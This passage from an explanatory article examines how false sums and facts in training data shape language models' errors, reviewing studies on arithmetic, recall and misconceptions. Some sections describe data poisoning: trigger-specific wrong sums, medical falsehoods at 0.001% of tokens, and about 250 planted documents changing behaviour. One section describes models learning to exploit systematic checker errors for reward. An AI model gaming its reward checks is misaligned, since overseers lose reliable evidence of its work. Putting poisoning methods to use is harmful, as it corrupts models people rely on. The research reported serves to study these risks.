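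The training penalty doesn't directly explain the remaining preference either. The formula for the extra penalty of departing from the corpus's frequencies gives about 0.016 per solution when the model gives the correct solution a probability of 59% instead of 50%, and the wrong ones a combined 41%. Training might not remove such a small difference, but the penalty is still lowest when the model matches the corpus, so the preference would have to come from something else, such as the model's limited size or the way it learns.

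Models might also learn to separate true statements from false ones, regardless of how short the rules are, if true statements tend to appear together and so do false ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, studied a very small model on text of this kind. Keeping track of whether the previous statements were true makes the next one easier to predict. This could lead a model to represent truth internally, but also to continue a false passage with more falsehoods.

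### Errors that the model can predict

A later experiment by Krestnikov tested whether predictability matters more than compression. Each false answer to a multiplication problem was the correct answer plus a number from a fixed table with ten entries. In the easiest version, the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem determined which entry to use. For example, if that digit is 3 and entry 3 in the table is 7, the false answer to 23 × 14 is 329 instead of 322. A model can learn this rule and predict the error.

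Krestnikov compared this with random errors, one consistent rule and a corpus without errors, using models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. The test problems did not appear in training. The figures are again the correct solution's share, on solutions of equal length:

| Parameters | Random errors | One consistent rule | Error depends on one digit | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 418 million | 56.8% | 50.2% | 44.7% | 97.9% |
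| 474 million | 54.9% | 49.9% | 43.4% | 97.2% |
| 1.12 billion | 55.5% | 49.5% | 43.8% | 98.1% |
| 2.16 billion | 54.5% | 50.7% | 43.1% | 96.4% |
| 3.08 billion | 56.6% | 49.3% | 43.7% | 99.0% |

Frequency matching predicts a share between 50% and about 51% in the first three columns of results. The preference for truth over random errors is small at every model size and doesn't grow between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters.

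Krestnikov also made the error harder to predict by basing it on the sum of two or three last digits. This raised the correct solution's share to about 49% at 474 million parameters. In another version, a fixed formula set the error using all the numbers in the problem. No model learned the formula, and the share was 54.8%, almost the same as for random errors. So an error that follows an exact rule can have almost the same effect as a random one if the model can't learn the rule.

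The 43% to 45% in the one-digit version is harder to interpret, because the models may have moved towards the false system or just been less sure of the correct answer. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still had 65.1% of the probability shared between it and the rule's false answer. The rest of the probability on wrong answers went to errors that the rule would not have produced. A rule that a model can learn also takes less capacity to store, so the result doesn't rule out the compression hypothesis.

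### What carries over to ordinary text

Krestnikov ran a similar test on 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing names, places, dates and other details. In the consistent version, every mention of France became Japan and every Paris became Tokyo. In the random version, each detail was replaced with a random one of the same type. When the replacements were consistent, models trained on an even mix of true and altered paragraphs preferred the true paragraph in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so they didn't filter out this kind of falsehood either.

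With random replacements, the models preferred the true paragraph in about 70% of pairs. There are so many possible false paragraphs that a model that only matches frequencies would prefer the true one in nearly every pair, so this result doesn't show a preference for truth. Krestnikov draws no conclusion from it. Measuring the true version's share of the probability among all possible versions didn't help, even for paragraphs with a single replaced detail. There were about 2,800 possible replacements, and the largest model gave the true one only 5.6% of the probability even when its training text contained no false paragraphs.

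The evidence for a preference beyond frequency therefore comes from one author and one family of mathematics problems. The models were small by current standards, and those with more than a billion parameters were trained only on artificial mathematics, using less than half of their training data. The type of network may also matter, since Krestnikov found little or no preference in a GPT-2-style model with 413 million parameters but did find one in a newer design of similar size. Krestnikov makes no claims about the models that people use.

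### Wrong sums in later training

A model that can already add might respond differently to errors. In a student project, *Attacking LLM's Arithmetic Ability Through Data Poisoning*, Kang, Jiang and Miao further trained Goat, a 7-billion-parameter model that other developers had already trained to do arithmetic. The training data included correct sums and four kinds of wrong ones. The report describes the results only in outline, so they are best read as a rough comparison.

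Random answers did little harm. In a second test, each wrong answer was the two numbers joined together, so 1234 + 5678 became 12345678. Accuracy stayed high until slightly more than half of the sums were wrong, then collapsed. Kang and colleagues explain both results by a majority rule like the one in the 2 + 2 example. They suggest that the collapse might have come a little after 50% because the model had already been trained in addition.

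The third kind of error was a carrying mistake in sums whose digits were all 6 or higher, such as 6789 + 9876 = 15665 instead of 16665. Accuracy fell gradually as these errors became more common, but the model's own mistakes didn't clearly follow the false rule. Kang and colleagues suggest that the rule was too complicated for the model to learn with limited further training. That explanation would fit Krestnikov's result for formulas that models couldn't learn.

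The fourth kind affected only sums in which both numbers began with 42. About one in 8,100 randomly chosen sums is of this type. Kang and colleagues added enough wrong ones to make up 5% of the training data. Correct examples were so rare that about 99.8% of the sums of this type in the data were wrong. The model usually got these sums wrong but still did well on others.

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports a more detailed test with small models that learned addition from scratch. The models first learned sums of up to 10 digits, then trained on their own answers to longer ones. The researchers next added 19-digit sums and replaced some of the answers with random numbers of the same length. The models still did well when 80% of these answers were wrong. But they also kept training on shorter sums that were mostly correct,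 so the share of errors in the whole corpus was much lower.

Errors that resembled the models' own mistakes, such as digits that were off by one or missing near the end, did more harm than random numbers. The models' actual mistakes also did more harm than random answers with a similar error rate. With further training on their own answers, the models got worse at the sums they had got wrong before, which suggests they were memorizing those mistakes. Many of the models still learned to add longer numbers.

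All of these tests put the error in the answer, but a writer can also copy the question wrongly. Someone who means 17 + 25 might type 17 + 26 = 42. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) tested random errors of this kind with simple logical functions instead of sums. For a large class of functions, transformers trained on the faulty inputs failed to learn the true rule, so random errors are not always harmless.

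The same distinction matters in post-training, where a checking program often decides which answers to reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls a checker's error random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on something else about the answer, such as its format. Suppose a checker randomly accepts a fraction *a* of wrong answers and randomly rejects a fraction *b* of right ones. In the paper's simple model, this multiplies the learning signal by 1 − *a* − *b*. If *a* is 10% and *b* is 20%, the signal is 70% as strong but still favours correct answers.

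Unlike a random error, a systematic error is one the model can learn to trigger. If a checker accepts any answer in a certain format, training will reward the format whether or not the sum is right. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that systematic checking errors can slow training, make performance level off or make it collapse, depending on the type of error. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes that paper's experiments as controlled arithmetic experiments and notes that the damage depended on the pattern of the errors, not their overall rate.

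## Working out a sum and recalling it

A model can treat a wrong sum as an exception only if it has learned another way to get the right answer. No rule gives a person's birthday, so a model either stores the date or guesses, but one procedure works for all sums. School addition needs only the 100 sums of two single digits, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, and a rule for carrying. A model that learned these could also do the many six-digit additions that never occur in its corpus.

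A stray "2 + 2 = 5" conflicts with this procedure. The step 2 + 2 = 4 is also part of 12 + 2 = 14, 32 + 42 = 74 and 520 + 326 = 846. If a model changed that step to give 5, it would answer 15, 75 and 856, and training would penalize it for all the correct sums of this kind in the corpus. It could instead keep the procedure and store the false line separately, but that takes up capacity and helps it predict only that one line. (A consistent false rule avoids this conflict, because it changes all the related sums together.)

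A model can still learn the false line despite the conflict, because training penalizes the model for failing to predict it, and a large enough model can learn both a procedure and some exceptions. How often this happens depends on what models learn from sums.

### How a language model subtracts 68 from 226

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked inside four language models while they did arithmetic. They mainly studied Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, without training it further in arithmetic. Llama3-8B has a single token for each whole number up to 1000, so it receives 226 − 68, one of their examples, as the four tokens 226, −, 68 and =. It must then produce the answer as the next token, without writing out any steps.

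The model passes these tokens through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, which processes the information at each token with thousands of small units called neurons. To find out which parts matter, Nikankin and colleagues ran the model on 226 − 68 but replaced one part's output with the output it had produced for another problem, such as 21 + 17. If this made the model much less likely to answer 158, that part was important.

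They found that the calculation goes roughly like this:

1. The perceptron in the first layer processes the two numbers and the minus sign.
2. A few attention units copy information about them to the "=" token, where the model has to make its prediction.
3. From about layer 16 onwards, the perceptrons at the "=" token raise the probability of 158.

The neurons in the last step each apply a rough rule rather than carrying out school subtraction. One neuron in layer 24, for example, responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and makes all the numbers in that range more likely. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers falls in a certain range. Each rule is too vague to give the answer alone, but together they can narrow it to one number. Suppose we add two invented rules to the one for 150 to 180, one favouring numbers that end in 8 and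 the other favouring 140 to 165. Only 158 fits all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination of rules a "bag of heuristics".

To check that the model depends on these rules, they switched off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy on the problems the rule applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The model still solved many of these problems, partly because other rules supported the right answer. Accuracy fell much further when they switched off neurons from several of the rules that applied to a problem.

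Llama3-8B therefore uses neither a table of sums nor the procedure that children learn. But like that procedure, its rules have an advantage over a table, because each one helps with many problems. There are about 26,000 subtractions of whole numbers up to 1000 with a result between 150 and 180. Training on a false answer to one of them creates very little pressure to change a neuron that helps with all the others.

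Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 of the model's correct answers with 50 of its wrong ones. Plenty of rules applied to the problems it got wrong, but together they gave the correct answer slightly less support than they did for the problems it got right. This kind of error can happen even if the corpus contains no false sums.

These findings may not apply to longer numbers or to models that split numbers into separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues also defined the types of rule themselves, by looking for patterns a person would recognize, although 91% of the most important neurons fitted at least one type. Other researchers had found that models with extra training in arithmetic represent numbers with repeating waves. Nikankin and colleagues accept this but regard it as only part of how models do arithmetic.

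### A rule and its exceptions in the same network

Such waves are easiest to see in the small networks that Doshi and colleagues trained on addition modulo 97. The rule for this kind of addition has a recognizable form, so the researchers could locate both the rule and the memorized wrong answers within a network.

Imagine a clock face with 97 positions. Adding two numbers means turning the hand twice, and a full turn brings it back to where it started, just as taking the remainder does. For 60 + 50, the hand makes one full turn and stops at 13. A network can do the same with cosine waves. For the numbers m and n, a neuron adds two waves, cos A and cos B, where A is 2πkm/97 and B is 2πkn/97, each plus a starting angle. The whole number k sets how quickly the wave repeats. The neuron then squares the result:

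(cos A + cos B)² = cos² A + cos² B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

The useful term is cos(A + B), because it depends on the sum of the two numbers. The network combines many neurons with different starting angles, so that the other terms cancel out. The score for a possible answer q is then proportional to

Σ cos(2πk(m + n − q) / 97)

where the sum runs over the different values of k. For the correct answer, m + n − q is either 0 or 97, so every cosine is 1 and the score is as high as possible. For a wrong answer, some of the waves are positive and others negative, and they largely cancel.

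The trained networks came close to this ideal solution. Doshi and colleagues measured how closely each neuron's weights resembled a single wave. In a network that had memorized the wrong answers but could also do new sums, some neurons were wave-like and others were irregular. When the researchers removed the most irregular neurons first, the network stopped repeating the wrong answers but still did well on new sums. When they removed the most wave-like neurons first, it could no longer do new sums but still repeated the wrong answers.

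Memorizing a falsehood therefore need not damage a working rule. A language model that stored errors in this way would repeat a false sum when asked for that exact sum, but would get other sums right. This is closer to the version of the argument that deals with each question separately than to the version about the whole corpus.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported in *Grokking* that networks trained on small sets of calculations may become accurate on new examples only long after they have memorized the training examples. This sudden late improvement is called grokking. Doshi and colleagues saw networks with enough weight decay later suddenly drop the wrong answers they had memorized. When the training set was large, networks corrected some of the wrong answers even without weight decay or a similar measure.

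### Wrong digits in worked steps

Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, further trained Pythia-410m, a language model with 410 million parameters that had already learned from ordinary text. They used 20,000 examples of addition with numbers of up to ten digits, and tested the model on 1,000 new ones. In one version of the training data, each example worked through the sum column by column, with the digits and the carry written out. In another, each example gave only the sum and its answer. The researchers changed some of the digits in the training examples at random, but never those in the numbers to be added.

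With worked steps, the model learned to add perfectly even when every example contained errors and 70% of the digits in the steps and answers were corrupted. At 90% corruption, it learned nothing. This is roughly what the earlier calculation for greedy decoding would suggest. If each corrupted digit is replaced at random by one of the other nine, at 70% the correct digit still appears in 30% of cases and each wrong digit in less than 8%. At 90%, all ten digits are equally common, so the text no longer indicates which is correct.

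Without worked steps, accuracy fell linearly as the share of examples with errors increased, reaching zero when every example had errors. The model was therefore right about as often as its examples were, much as the original argument predicts. The number of wrong digits in each faulty example made little difference, likely because an answer is correct only if all its digits are. Even if only a quarter of the digits are corrupted, only about 6% of ten-digit answers are still correct (0.75 to the power of 10).

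The correct digit was still the most common one at each position, so the greedy-decoding calculation predicts a much better result than this. But that calculation assumes that the model has learned how often each digit follows a given sum, and almost every ten-digit sum in this experiment appeared only once. A model has to learn that different sums share steps before it can learn that most examples follow the rules of addition.

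Worked steps make this much easier. The 20,000 examples contain more than 100,000 columns of digits but only 200 combinations of two digits and a possible carry, so each combination comes up hundreds of times on average, and random errors in it can cancel out. Without the steps, the model has to work out the effect of all the carries by itself, and the first digit of the answer can depend on every digit to its right.

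The model could learn addition from correct answers alone. When Havrilla and Iyer deleted all the worked steps but left the answers intact, it got up to 91% of the sums right. They suggest that worked steps help partly because a model needs far fewer examples to learn from them. With steps, 1,000 error-free examples were enough for perfect accuracy. Repetition may also have mattered, although they didn't test this. The models that saw only answers had more opportunity to memorize wrong ones, because they went through their examples 100 times, compared with 10 times for the others.

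### Errors that carry forward

The digits that Havrilla and Iyer corrupted in this experiment were local errors, because they were changed in a finished solution and the steps around them stayed the same. To add 47 and 38, for example, a writer works out 7 + 8 = 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then works out 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, which gives 85. If a typing slip turns the 15 into 12, the next lines still carry 1 and reach 85. But if the writer forgets to carry the 1, the error spreads to the later steps, so the next one becomes 4 + 3 = 7 and the answer becomes 75.

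In a second experiment, the researchers introduced errors while a program was working out each solution, so that later steps used the wrong numbers. When every example could contain such errors, the model failed completely once the program changed more than half of the new numbers it calculated. With local errors, the model had kept working until about three quarters of the digits were wrong. Havrilla and Iyer suggest that a model can make up for a local error by using several earlier steps, most of which still point to the right answer. An error that carries forward may make all the later steps wrong, which leaves the model less correct text to use. These errors also made some solutions much longer, which may have made them harder to learn from.

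The error rate of a corpus doesn't distinguish between these cases. A hundred solutions with a misprinted digit and a hundred in which the writer forgot to carry might at first contain the same number of false statements, but the second set would have more wrong steps and more wrong answers.

Errors in a prompt had a different effect from errors in training. Havrilla and Iyer gave GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, six worked examples of their addition method and asked it to do a new ten-digit sum the same way. It got 92% of the sums right when the examples were correct. As the share of examples with wrong digits rose, accuracy fell steadily to zero. The researchers think this is because the method was unusual and GPT-4 had to learn it from those six examples alone. So a model that would do a sum correctly without any examples might still get it wrong if its prompt contains bad ones.

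### Training on solutions with wrong answers

Most real solutions with a wrong answer also contain some correct steps. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can learn from such solutions. They had Gemma-2-27B-IT write solutions to the school word problems in GSM8K, then trained Gemma-2-2B, a smaller base model with about 2 billion parameters, on 594 that ended in a wrong answer.

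If the model had matched the accuracy of the final answers in its training data, it would have got every problem wrong. Instead, its best accuracy on new problems was about 40%, compared with 38% after training on machine-written solutions with correct answers and 29% after training on correct solutions written by people. Chandra and colleagues attribute the poor result with human solutions partly to style, since a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own. Comparing the two sets of machine-written solutions is therefore a better way to judge the effect of errors.

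Training on wrong answers didn't always work better than training on correct ones. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the same model scored 19% after training on wrong answers and 23% after training on correct ones. On Countdown, which involves combining a few given numbers to reach a target, it scored 16% after training on wrong answers and 36% after training on correct ones. Countdown needs an exact sequence of calculations, so a small mistake is more likely to ruin the whole solution.

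A final answer is also only a rough guide to whether a solution is sound. Chandra and colleagues examined ten of the larger model's solutions with wrong answers and found only minor problems in six. Of ten solutions with correct answers, four were fundamentally flawed. In one, the model counted some possibilities twice and reached the right total by luck.

The researchers also had the larger model write solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false theorems. They mixed these with solutions that had correct answers and trained Gemma-2-2B on the mixture. The last column shows what would happen if accuracy fell in proportion to the share of flawed solutions:

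| Share of fully flawed solutions | Best accuracy on MATH | Accuracy if it fell in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% | 17% |
| 50% | 14% | 12% |
| 75% | 12% | 6% |
| 100% | 8% | 0% |

Before this training, the model had solved 12% of the problems without examples in the prompt. Training only on flawed solutions made it worse, but it kept some of what it had learned from its original corpus. The periods of further training were short, and a model that had seen only flawed solutions from the start might have done much worse.

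### Wrong sums with no false sum to copy

A model can also get a sum wrong even when its corpus contains only correct arithmetic. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) compared the accuracy of an older model, GPT-J-6B, with how often different numbers appeared in its training corpus. They gave the model two examples, then asked it to add or multiply two numbers, the first below 100 and the second between 1 and 50.

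The model got 88% of the additions right. Accuracy was about 17 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most common tenth than among the least common tenth. For multiplication, average accuracy was 36% and the gap was 78 points. Even the less common numbers appeared millions of times in the corpus.

A model that had fully learned how to multiply would do equally well with 23 and 24. GPT-J-6B did more than 20 points better with 24, which appeared more often in its training data. Razeghi and colleagues counted how often numbers appeared but didn't check whether the sums around them were right, so the gap could exist even if every sum were correct. Part of the gap may also arise because common numbers such as 10 are often easier to multiply.

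Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, found a more extreme gap in what models learn. They trained small models on 10,000 correct single-digit additions and subtractions. None of the problems contained the number zero, although the digit 0 could appear at the end of an answer such as 10. The models learned these problems but failed on new ones that included zero, such as 2 + 6 + 0. One model, the size of GPT-2, had first learned from a large collection of English text without arithmetic, but this didn't help it work out how zero behaves.

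After training on 64 problems with zero (0.64% of the training data), that model got more than 60% of new problems with zero right, and after 1,024 it got more than 90% right. When the researchers instead left out a digit from the middle of the range, such as 4 or 5, the models did much better on problems with that digit than on problems with zero. The researchers suggest that a model can fill in a missing digit from the digits on either side of it, but can't easily go beyond the ends of the range. So a procedure that works on most unseen sums can still fail on some simple ones, even when the training data contains no false sums.

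### Adding numbers with up to 100 digits

Larger models also make this kind of mistake when the numbers are long. In *AI-rithmetic*, a Google study, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested several well-known models on numbers of 1 to 100 digits. For each length, they generated 100 pairs of random numbers and told the model to write only the answer. Every model became much less accurate as the numbers grew, except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits.

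Many of the wrong answers fell into two groups. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5679006. In a close carry error, the model carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from a column that adds up to 10. It might answer 798 instead of 698 for 451 + 247, or 608 instead of 708 for 451 + 257.

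| Model | Share of wrong answers due to misalignment or close carries |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close carry errors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mostly misaligned the numbers. People also make carry errors, so some models may have learned a few of these errors from text. But a corpus is very unlikely to contain enough wrong sums with 50 or 100 digits to explain these results.

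The misalignment errors also seem to come from how models divide numbers into tokens, rather than from mistakes in the training text. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Its tokens divide a number into groups of three digits from the left, so it receives 1234567 as 123, 456 and 7, with a shorter group at the end unless the length is a multiple of three. When Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o misaligned numbers, they most often shifted them by three places, and Bie and colleagues found that both models divide numbers into groups of three. The Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to use a separate token for each digit, usually shifted them by one place. In each case, the typical shift is the length of one full token. A person who set out a sum carelessly would have no particular reason to shift a number by exactly three places.

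### How errors add up in long sums

Bie and colleagues describe the close carry errors with a simple formula. Suppose a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, whatever happened at the others. The probability that it gets all n of them right is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

About a fifth of the columns in a random addition involve a close carry. This is because 19 of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9 or 10, and the share is the same if there is already a 1 to carry. The table shows how a small error rate per carry affects whole sums:

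| Digits in each number | Close carries | Correct if p = 1% | Correct if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 96% | 81% |
| 50 | 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 75 | 15 | 86% | 46% |
| 100 | 20 | 82% | 36% |

To test the formula, the researchers chose sums with exactly 15 close carries and recorded how many each model got right before its first mistake. If the errors are independent, the probability of getting exactly i carries right and then making a mistake is p(1 − p)ⁱ. The results were often close to this, especially for Gemma 3 27B, but several models made a mistake at the last close carry less often than the formula predicts. The formula also leaves out misalignment, which can make a whole answer wrong.

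In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) reject the idea that each token of an answer has an independent chance of being wrong. They studied addition and seven other tasks using three models that reason before they answer. In their slides for the paper, they give the example of a model that was asked for 9627541239 + 2928938366 and answered 12556479065. The correct answer is 12556479605, so the model had swapped a 6 and a 0.

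In their explanation, a model should attend to only a few digits at each step, but its attention also picks up a little from digits that don't matter. These small errors build up as the input gets longer, and the model chooses the right token only while the total error stays below a threshold. Because the model uses the same slightly faulty parameters at every step, the errors tend to push in the same direction.

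The formula that Raju and Netrapalli derive from this has two adjustable numbers. One, r, describes how much error builds up, and the other, q, is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. When q is 2, the formula for the accuracy on numbers with c digits reduces to

1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

For ordinary addition, they estimated r at about 0.004 for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, and q at 1.5 and 2.3 respectively. The table below uses r = 0.004 and q = 2. In the middle column, every digit instead has the same independent chance of error, set so that the two calculations agree at ten digits.

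| Digits in each number | Correct with independent errors | Correct with errors that build up |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 92% | 92% |
| 20 | 84% | 46% |
| 40 | 71% | 14% |

Accuracy falls gradually from the start if errors are independent, but if they build up, the model is almost perfect on short sums and then gets worse quickly on longer ones. The second pattern fit most of the results better.

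The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Bie and colleagues looked at where the first carrying mistake occurred in sums of similar length, typically about 75 digits, so their test can't show whether the chance of a mistake at each carry is lower in shorter sums. Raju and Netrapalli measured how accuracy on whole answers changed with length, counting every kind of mistake. A model's mistakes could be nearly independent within one long sum and still become more frequent as sums get longer.

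Neither formula includes the share of false sums in the corpus. The same model can be almost perfect on five-digit numbers and wrong most of the time on much longer ones, so it has no single error rate it could have copied from its training text.

### What written steps and code change

Reasoning before answering doesn't remove these mistakes, since the models that Raju and Netrapalli tested already reasoned first. Their formula failed completely for one of these models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on ordinary addition. They suspected that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, so they wrote a prompt that told it, step by step, to split each number into digits, reverse the lists, pair up the digits, add each pair, deal with the carries and put the answer back together. With this prompt, the model's results fitted the formula.

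The prescribed steps also lowered the estimate of r from 0.0041 to 0.0017 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 0.0039 to 0.0010 for DeepSeek R1. According to the formula, if r falls fourfold and q stays the same, a model can add numbers twice as long with the same accuracy. A similar approach worked for multiplication. When the prompt made Gemini 2.5 Flash label each digit with its place in the number, it did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt.

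Running code helps more, because the model no longer has to do the sum itself. In tests by Bie and colleagues, the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code usually wrote a short Python program, and stayed far more accurate on long numbers than the other models. It still made some mistakes, either because it didn't use the program or because it copied the result incorrectly.

These figures show that a model can fail at addition for reasons unrelated to false sums in its corpus, and that changing how it works out the answer can reduce those failures without changing the corpus. We can't use them to estimate how often current models get long sums wrong, because the models date from 2024 and 2025 and newer ones have since replaced them.

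## Facts that cannot be worked out

A model can work out a sum it has never seen, but it cannot work out Adam Kalai's birthday from other people's birthdays. Its answer depends on how often the corpus states the date, whether those statements agree, and what kind of text they appear in. Frequencies in the corpus should therefore explain more of a model's mistakes about such facts than about sums. But a model also makes mistakes about facts even when its corpus contains no errors about them.

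### Why a base model makes errors when its corpus has none

To explain these mistakes, Kalai and colleagues compare answering a question with an easier task, which is to judge whether a given answer is valid. They imagine a test in which half the answers are true ones from the corpus and half are plausible false ones chosen at random. A language model can take this test without any further training. If a question has E possible false answers, the model accepts an answer when it gives it a probability above 1/E, and rejects it otherwise. They prove that

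error rate when answering ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid answers to a question, including "I don't know". The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is by comparing how often its own answers exceed the 1/E threshold with how often the answers in the corpus do.

A model can fail the test in two ways, and in both it gives probability to false answers. If it accepts a false answer, it gave that answer a probability above 1/E, so it will sometimes print it. If it rejects a true answer, part of the corpus lies below the threshold. A well-calibrated model puts about as much probability below the threshold as the corpus does. The true answers there have a total probability of at most V/E, because each has at most 1/E, so the rest must be on false answers.

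If a person's birthday isn't in the corpus, the model can't tell the true date from a random one, so it gets half of the test wrong. With 364 false dates and two valid answers (the true date and "I don't know"), the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364 − δ, or about 99.5% minus δ. A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but people in the corpus usually give the date, so the model would match the corpus poorly and its δ would be close to 1.

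A model that has learned to add can pass the same test for sums it has never seen. Its error rate on the test is then close to zero, so the formula no longer implies that it must make errors.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often people will ask about a birthday that isn't in the corpus, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday statements in a large corpus are about people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of further statements from the same source would be about people who haven't come up yet. The facts that appear once mainly serve to estimate how many are missing, and a model may well have memorized them.

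Suppose a corpus has N birthday statements, all of them true, and a share s of them appear only once. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With s = 20% and E = 364, the formula gives these minimum error rates for a perfectly calibrated model (δ = 0):

| Birthday statements in the corpus | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | No minimum |
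| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% |

They also show that some training method would almost certainly keep the error rate below about 20.1% with 100 million statements. The lowest error rate that a calibrated model can achieve when trained on a corpus of that size is therefore between 18% and 20.1%, although the corpus contains no errors and the original argument implies that the model would make none.

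The result assumes that each correct answer is random and independent of the others, which is roughly true of birthdays but not of sums. It also assumes that each answer can be written in only one way, and that users ask about each person as often as that person appears in the corpus. The model will do better than the formula suggests if users mostly ask about Einstein, and worse if they mostly ask about their neighbours. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher when the corpus contains mistakes.

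The model must also be well calibrated, which the usual training penalty encourages. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and less so afterwards. The minimum therefore applies to base models. To show that it need not apply to other systems, they describe a program that never states a falsehood. It answers questions such as "3 + 8" with a calculator, looks up facts such as the chemical symbol for gold in a database, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

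### How often the corpus states a fact

Recall improves gradually with frequency, from facts missing from the training text to facts that everyone knows. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* measured this in OLMo-7B, a model whose training corpus is public. The researchers tested 1,197 facts in 12 languages, such as the capital of France, and counted the documents that mentioned both parts of each fact (here "France" and "Paris"). After training on about 1.7 trillion tokens, the probability of correct recall rose almost linearly with the logarithm of this count (correlation 0.93). An increase from 10 documents to 100 therefore raised the probability about as much as an increase from 1,000 to 10,000.

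The researchers also tried to predict from frequency alone whether the model would recall a fact. For English, the best rule was to predict success for any fact that appeared in at least 108 documents. This was right 82% of the time, only slightly better than always predicting success, because the model recalled roughly 80% of the English facts. Frequency was a better predictor in Russian, where the model recalled nearly every fact that appeared in more than 1,000 documents.

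A document can mention France and Paris without stating that Paris is the capital, and it can also name the wrong capital. The counts therefore measure how much text in a corpus relates to a fact, not what share of its statements about that fact are true.

How the text presents a fact also matters. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) give the example of the footballer Diego Maradona and his much less famous brother Raul. A larger OLMo model confirmed that Diego has a sibling named Raul, but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego. Across many pairs of siblings, spouses, twin towns and neighbouring places, the models recognized a fact more often when a name common in the corpus came before a rare one. When both names were common, the order made no significant difference.

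Anyone who understands the word "sibling" can turn the first statement about the Maradonas into the second. The models often didn't, which suggests that they had learned something closer to the wording of a sentence than to the fact it states. However, He and colleagues counted how often models accepted true statements, so a model that was more likely to accept any statement beginning with a famous name could produce the same pattern.

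### A few false statements can decide the answer

In the earlier example, most of the corpus's answers to 17 + 25 were wrong, although the corpus as a whole had almost no errors. A model might still get that sum right by using what it had learned from other sums, but it cannot work out most facts from other facts in this way.

Suppose nine pages give the same wrong founding year for a small town because their writers copied it from an old guidebook, and three other pages give the right year. A model can't work out the right year from the founding years of other towns, so those nine pages can lead it to give the wrong one even if every other statement in a corpus of a billion statements is true. Krestnikov's small models likewise failed to filter out false Wikipedia details when the replacements were consistent.

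Popular misconceptions are the most familiar case of this. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published *TruthfulQA*, a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. One of the questions is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, truthfully answered 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same type. Frequency matching would explain this if larger models reproduce their corpora more closely, including the misconceptions.

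This is some of the best evidence for the original argument, although it concerns beliefs, not sums. Lin and colleagues deliberately looked for questions that GPT-3 would get wrong, so the 58% figure doesn't measure how often it was wrong in general. Post-training also makes a large difference. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI found that the base model did only slightly better on this test than GPT-3.5 but improved greatly after post-training.

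In 2025, Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical falsehoods made a model more likely to produce harmful medical statements. The model still did as well as an unaltered one on standard medical tests. The falsehoods all concerned a few topics, so an error rate of one in 100,000 across the whole corpus would not have revealed the problem.

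Souly and colleagues found that about 250 planted documents were enough to change how models behaved, whether the models had 600 million or 13 billion parameters. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest, so planted documents made up a far smaller share of its training text, but the effect was about the same. If the effect depended on the corpus's error rate, it should have been weaker in the largest model.

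The second result doesn't carry over directly to false statements. The planted documents taught the models an odd behaviour in a situation that ordinary text almost never contains, so there was no correct text to compete with them. But 250 planted copies of "2 + 2 = 5" would compete with an enormous number of copies of "2 + 2 = 4", and with all the other sums that depend on it.

### Which sources a model follows

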